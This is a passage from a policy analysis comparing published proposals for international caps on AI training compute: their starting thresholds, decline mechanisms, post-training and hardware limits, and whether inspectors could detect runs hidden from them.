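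Larger controlled experiments would also help measure how an algorithm's advantage changes with scale. Forethought explains that if the advantage depends on scale, researchers have to test the algorithm at many scales, because it might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP and a thousand at 10^25. Patel and Han's experiments combining old and new recipes with old and new data stopped at 10^19 FLOP. They used one recipe and one collection of data for each of seven years, which makes 49 possible combinations. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, training all 49 would cost roughly half a million dollars at 10^22 FLOP each, or about five million at 10^23. Either is very little for a group of governments, and the runs would be close to the sizes that a falling cap would allow.

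Ho would also like estimates of progress in post-training, which both main sets of controlled experiments leave out. Researchers could apply the post-training methods of successive years to one base model and compare how much compute it takes to reach the same score with each. This would help show whether reasoning training was a single jump or part of a lasting trend. If it was a single jump, much of the upper half of Ho's interval would become hard to defend.

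## What starting caps and decline rates do published proposals contain?

Published proposals set the starting cap anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Most provide for the cap to fall as methods improve, but they give an official or a committee the power to lower it instead of fixing a yearly rate.

### Starting caps and the reasons for them

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, and keep lowering the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. He argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. He did not specify a starting cap or a rate of decline.

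Later in 2023, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft treaty banning AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and requiring governments to regulate those above 10^21. Miotti calls both figures imperfect proxies for dangerous capability and doesn't explain the choice of either.

Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as training, so people would have to give up any existing model above the cap. A model trained legally with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would also become illegal to own once the cap dropped below that figure, unless the treaty judged each model by the cap in force when its training began.

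Two drafts from 2025 also cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP to start, but let people keep the models they have. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that September. The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November and reuses much of the treaty's text. Both drafts require developers to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

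Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some room for progress. They note that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. For the reporting threshold, they note that models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

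The highest caps are a thousand times higher. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The cap is meant to prevent runaway development of superintelligence, and Aguirre accepts that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. Other rules would cover those systems. For example, developers would be liable for any harm caused by AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous, but models at or below a tenth of the cap would be exempt.

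*A Narrow Path*, an April 2025 plan by Miotti and others, has the same cap of 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). This cap is a thousand times higher than the one in Miotti's earlier proposal, which appeared about a year and a half before. Because efficiency improved in the meantime, at g = 10 the later cap allows about 30,000 times the effective compute that the earlier one did when it appeared.

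*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how to enforce a cap, for instance with chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as the kind of ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite.

### Monitored bands, post-training and hardware speed

Most of the proposals also regulate a band of training runs below the cap. The band spans a factor of 1,000 in Miotti's treaty and a factor of 100 in both 2025 treaty drafts, Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*. If the band's lower edge stays fixed, a cap falling tenfold a year reaches it after three years in Miotti's treaty and after two in the others.

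A treaty body can also use the band to help decide when to lower the cap. Scher and colleagues propose that it test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see whether they improve despite the ban on research. This works only if the models are comparable and the body tests them often.

The two 2025 treaty drafts are the only proposals with a separate numerical limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

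Aguirre instead counts all the compute that contributed to a model, including data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, training the teacher. If a base model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a company fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^26, the total would exceed 10^27 and the model would be illegal. But trial models that a company examines and discards don't count, so it could train twenty models just under the cap and keep the best. The MIRI draft is stricter because it counts a large search over training settings as a single run.

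The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which a literal reading of the definition would exclude. Both 2025 drafts avoid this problem by using the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations.

Limits on hardware speed vary even more than limits on training. Aguirre would ban AI systems from running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the top speed of 100,000 H100s. At that speed, a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token could write about 1.7 billion tokens a second, so the limit would affect only enormous deployments. *A Narrow Path* bans speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. If that covers training clusters, it is tighter than the plan's training cap, because a cluster at that speed would need more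 than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP. The two treaty drafts require governments to put any group of more than 16 H100s under monitoring, but don't limit the size of a monitored data centre.

| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Regulated from (FLOP) | Post-training | Hardware speed | How the cap changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | No figure | No figure | No separate limit | Large clusters shut down | Falls as algorithms improve, no rate |
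| Miotti, late 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | No separate limit | No limit | Review at least once a year, no rate |
| *Keep the Future Human*, February 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Counts towards the total | 10^20 FLOP/s for running AI, extra checks on clusters from 10^18 | International agency may lower or raise it, no rate |
| *A Narrow Path*, April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that add capability | Banned above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed from 10^17 | Koopmanschap and Barten list starting figures only |
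| Al Ramiah and colleagues, September 2025 | 10^25, as an example | No figure | No separate limit | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | Expert panel guided by capability tests, no rate |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, September 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Technical head proposes, council majority approves, no rate |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Technical head proposes, each council member has a veto, no rate |

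Koopmanschap and Barten compiled a similar table for four of these proposals. Their figures match those in the MIRI agreement and Aguirre's essay, but they describe Aguirre's 10^25 FLOP threshold as a licensing rule, while the essay only requires companies to register their runs. They also list 10^25 FLOP as a strict cap in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that paper gives it as an example of ceilings that "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the table may reflect what that team intended, but someone reading only the earlier paper wouldn't conclude that it proposes a ban at 10^25 FLOP.

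### Who could lower the cap, and by how much?

If the treaty sets no rate of decline, the rules for changing the cap matter as much as the starting figure. Miotti would have all member countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Once countries had negotiated an international agency, it would take over the reviews. The draft acknowledges that dangerous AI will need less compute over time as algorithms and prompting improve. But with annual meetings and g = 10, permitted effective compute could grow tenfold between revisions.

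Both 2025 drafts let the head of a technical body lower the cap for thirty days in an emergency, but they differ over who must then approve the change. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an executive council of 15 countries votes by simple majority if it can't agree within 24 hours. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough to keep the lower cap. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would each have a veto.

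That makes the earlier draft much better suited to a cap that has to keep falling. If the technical head relied on the emergency power, the council would have to approve twelve cuts a year, and under the MIRI agreement either country could block any of them. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer countries have to agree to any change, but this helps only when both countries want a lower cap.

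Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap "to compensate for better algorithms", or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. The essay's chapter on compute limits, *How to not build AGI*, also describes chips that can perform only a licensed number of operations before they need new permission. With such chips, an agency could enforce a lower cap by issuing smaller licences, without reinspecting every data centre.

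Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to a rule for how far to lower the cap. They propose convening experts regularly and using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the experts would adjust the cap. If the model needed only a quarter of the compute, the natural adjustment would be to divide the cap by four, though the paper leaves the details to later research. It also recommends a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise.

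The rule responds only after someone has shown that an equally strong model can be trained with less compute. Developers under a cap would seldom show this, because they gain more by training stronger models with all the compute they are allowed. The treaty body would have to train smaller models itself or estimate the saving from the stronger models' higher scores, which is much harder.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent in international law for a written schedule. It set dates by which countries had to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments made the cuts faster. Negotiators of a compute cap could also write a schedule, with a default rate of decline that applies unless the members agree on another.

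### Years of progress between the caps

Efficiency gains can make up for a thousandfold difference between two caps within a few years. The table shows how long models under the lower cap take to match the strongest model that the higher cap allows today, if neither cap falls.

| Caps compared (FLOP) | Factor | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 and 10^25 | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
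| 10^25 and 10^27 | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^24 and 10^27 | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

At g = 10, starting at 10^24 instead of 10^27 therefore gains three years. That time is valuable if governments use it to agree on a decline rate. If they never agree, then after three years the 10^24 cap will allow models as capable as those a 10^27 cap would have allowed at the start.

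The publication dates also affect the comparison. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement both set a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but they appeared about two years apart. At g = 10, the same cap allowed models with 100 times as much effective compute in late 2025 as in late 2023. The next table shows what each cap would have to be in December 2026 to be as strict as it was when published.

| Proposal | Published cap (FLOP) | Equivalent now at g = 3 | Equivalent now at g = 10 |
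|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

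Miotti's figure is the most out of date. At g = 10, the cap would now have to equal the treaty's lower threshold of 10^21, leaving no regulated band between them.

A footnote in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* cites an estimate that the compute needed for image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, Aguirre writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Most estimates for language models are higher than 2.5, so a fixed limit would probably become useless sooner than the footnote implies.

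### The caps against the models of 2026

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much compute it takes to train their best models. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He was arguing that a safety threshold of 10^25, a hundred times lower, would burden small developers. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that Sacks's figure is too high for many leading models, though it may be right for the largest.

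| Cap (FLOP) | Compared with Sacks's figure of 10^27 | Compared with Anthropic's bound of 10^26 | Open models near the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A thousandth | A hundredth | Allows Qwen3-30B-A3B (7 × 10^23), forbids Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | A hundredth | A tenth | Allows gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24), forbids Llama 3 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 10^27 | Equal | Ten times higher | Allows all of these |

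A cap of 10^24 FLOP is thus far below the frontier by either measure. It would forbid repeating the training of many models that people can already download, including DeepSeek-R1. Which models it allows can look arbitrary. Of the two Qwen3 models in the table, it allows only the one with almost four times as many parameters, because that model uses a small part of them for each token and so takes less compute to train.

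If Sacks is right, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would roughly freeze the size of the largest training runs, but if Anthropic's models are more typical, it would hardly restrict anyone at first. Companies whose best models took 10^26 FLOP could still make their runs ten times larger, and at g = 10 a year's efficiency gains would add another factor of ten, so by the end of 2027 they could legally train a model with 100 times the effective compute of their current best. Someone who believes that superintelligence needs much more than that might accept this, but Aguirre offers no evidence about how much it needs.

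Negotiators who relied on public estimates to set a limit at the current frontier could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Could inspectors find a run above the cap?

Lower caps are safer but harder to enforce, because a developer needs fewer hidden chips to exceed them. To perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, a developer needs about 64,000 H100s running at half their top speed. For 10^25 FLOP it needs about 640, and for 10^24 about 64.

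Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a facility uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. The cooling units of a facility with 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If the owners try to hide the chips, inspectors can't rule out the existence of even a facility with tens of thousands.

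A secret run above a cap of 10^27 would therefore need a building that satellites could probably spot, while a run just above 10^24 could take place in a container. The higher cap would lose this advantage as it fell. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A cap that starts at 10^27 reaches that level after 20 months if it falls threefold a year, or after ten months if it falls tenfold.

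A low cap depends on knowing where the chips are from the start, so Scher and colleagues would make governments locate existing chips and move them into monitored facilities within 120 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and watching declared ones would keep working as the cap falls, because only a few companies make the chips and inspectors can monitor each one. The weak point is finding old chips that owners never declared. They roughly estimate that the owners of around a million advanced AI chips can't be identified from public records. If each chip were as fast as an H100, they could perform more than 15,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

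### Proposals from 2026 that limit something else

The AI Futures Project has moved away from a cap on each training run. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out several options for American law in *How to pace the US frontier*, which they hope will later become part of an international agreement. They were responding to more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, who had just asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI development.

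One option is to require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to serving outside customers (say, 70%) and to safety research that it publishes (say, 25%). That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities towards that remainder, including experiments with algorithms, generating and filtering data, and the company's own use of AI for this work. Companies would publish their figures every two weeks or so, and outside auditors would check them.

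Limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research can slow algorithmic progress, which a cap on single training runs hardly does. In Cotra's simple model, cutting that share from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow research by a factor of about 1.8 and reduce a g of 10 to 3.5. Cutting it to 5% would reduce g to 1.9. These figures assume that the number of researchers, human and AI, doesn't change.

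But limiting the share of a company's compute doesn't limit the amount. If its stock of chips doubles every year, 20% of the stock will equal 66% of the original stock after 1.7 years, and 5% will after 3.7 years. Efficiency gains also mean that each remaining operation achieves more. A limit on shares slows progress without stopping it at any particular level of capability. Lifland and colleagues recommend that governments measure capabilities and adjust the shares to match. A treaty body setting a compute cap would have much the same task, but would also have to convert the measurements into FLOP.

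ptd would tie the safety share to capability from the beginning and raise it as models improve. Faster algorithmic progress would then bring the requirement forward. But companies could go on improving their models after they had met it.

Another option from Lifland and colleagues would bar companies from using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after it finished training. The faster algorithms improve, the further the permitted models would lag behind the newest ones. At g = 3, efficiency gains over nine months multiply effective compute by 2.3, and at g = 10 by 5.6. The permitted models would still get better every month, so the rule would delay the use of stronger models in research without limiting how strong those models could become.

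Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. For illustration, companies might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, which would add up to about 11% over a year. A developer could then choose a safer algorithm that needed ten times as much compute, which a compute cap might forbid because it treats all operations alike. But assessors would have to estimate the risk, and the group admits that such judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

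*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's longer plan, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A fixed compute cap alone could not achieve that ten-year delay, because at g = 10 it would need a ten-billion-fold starting margin.
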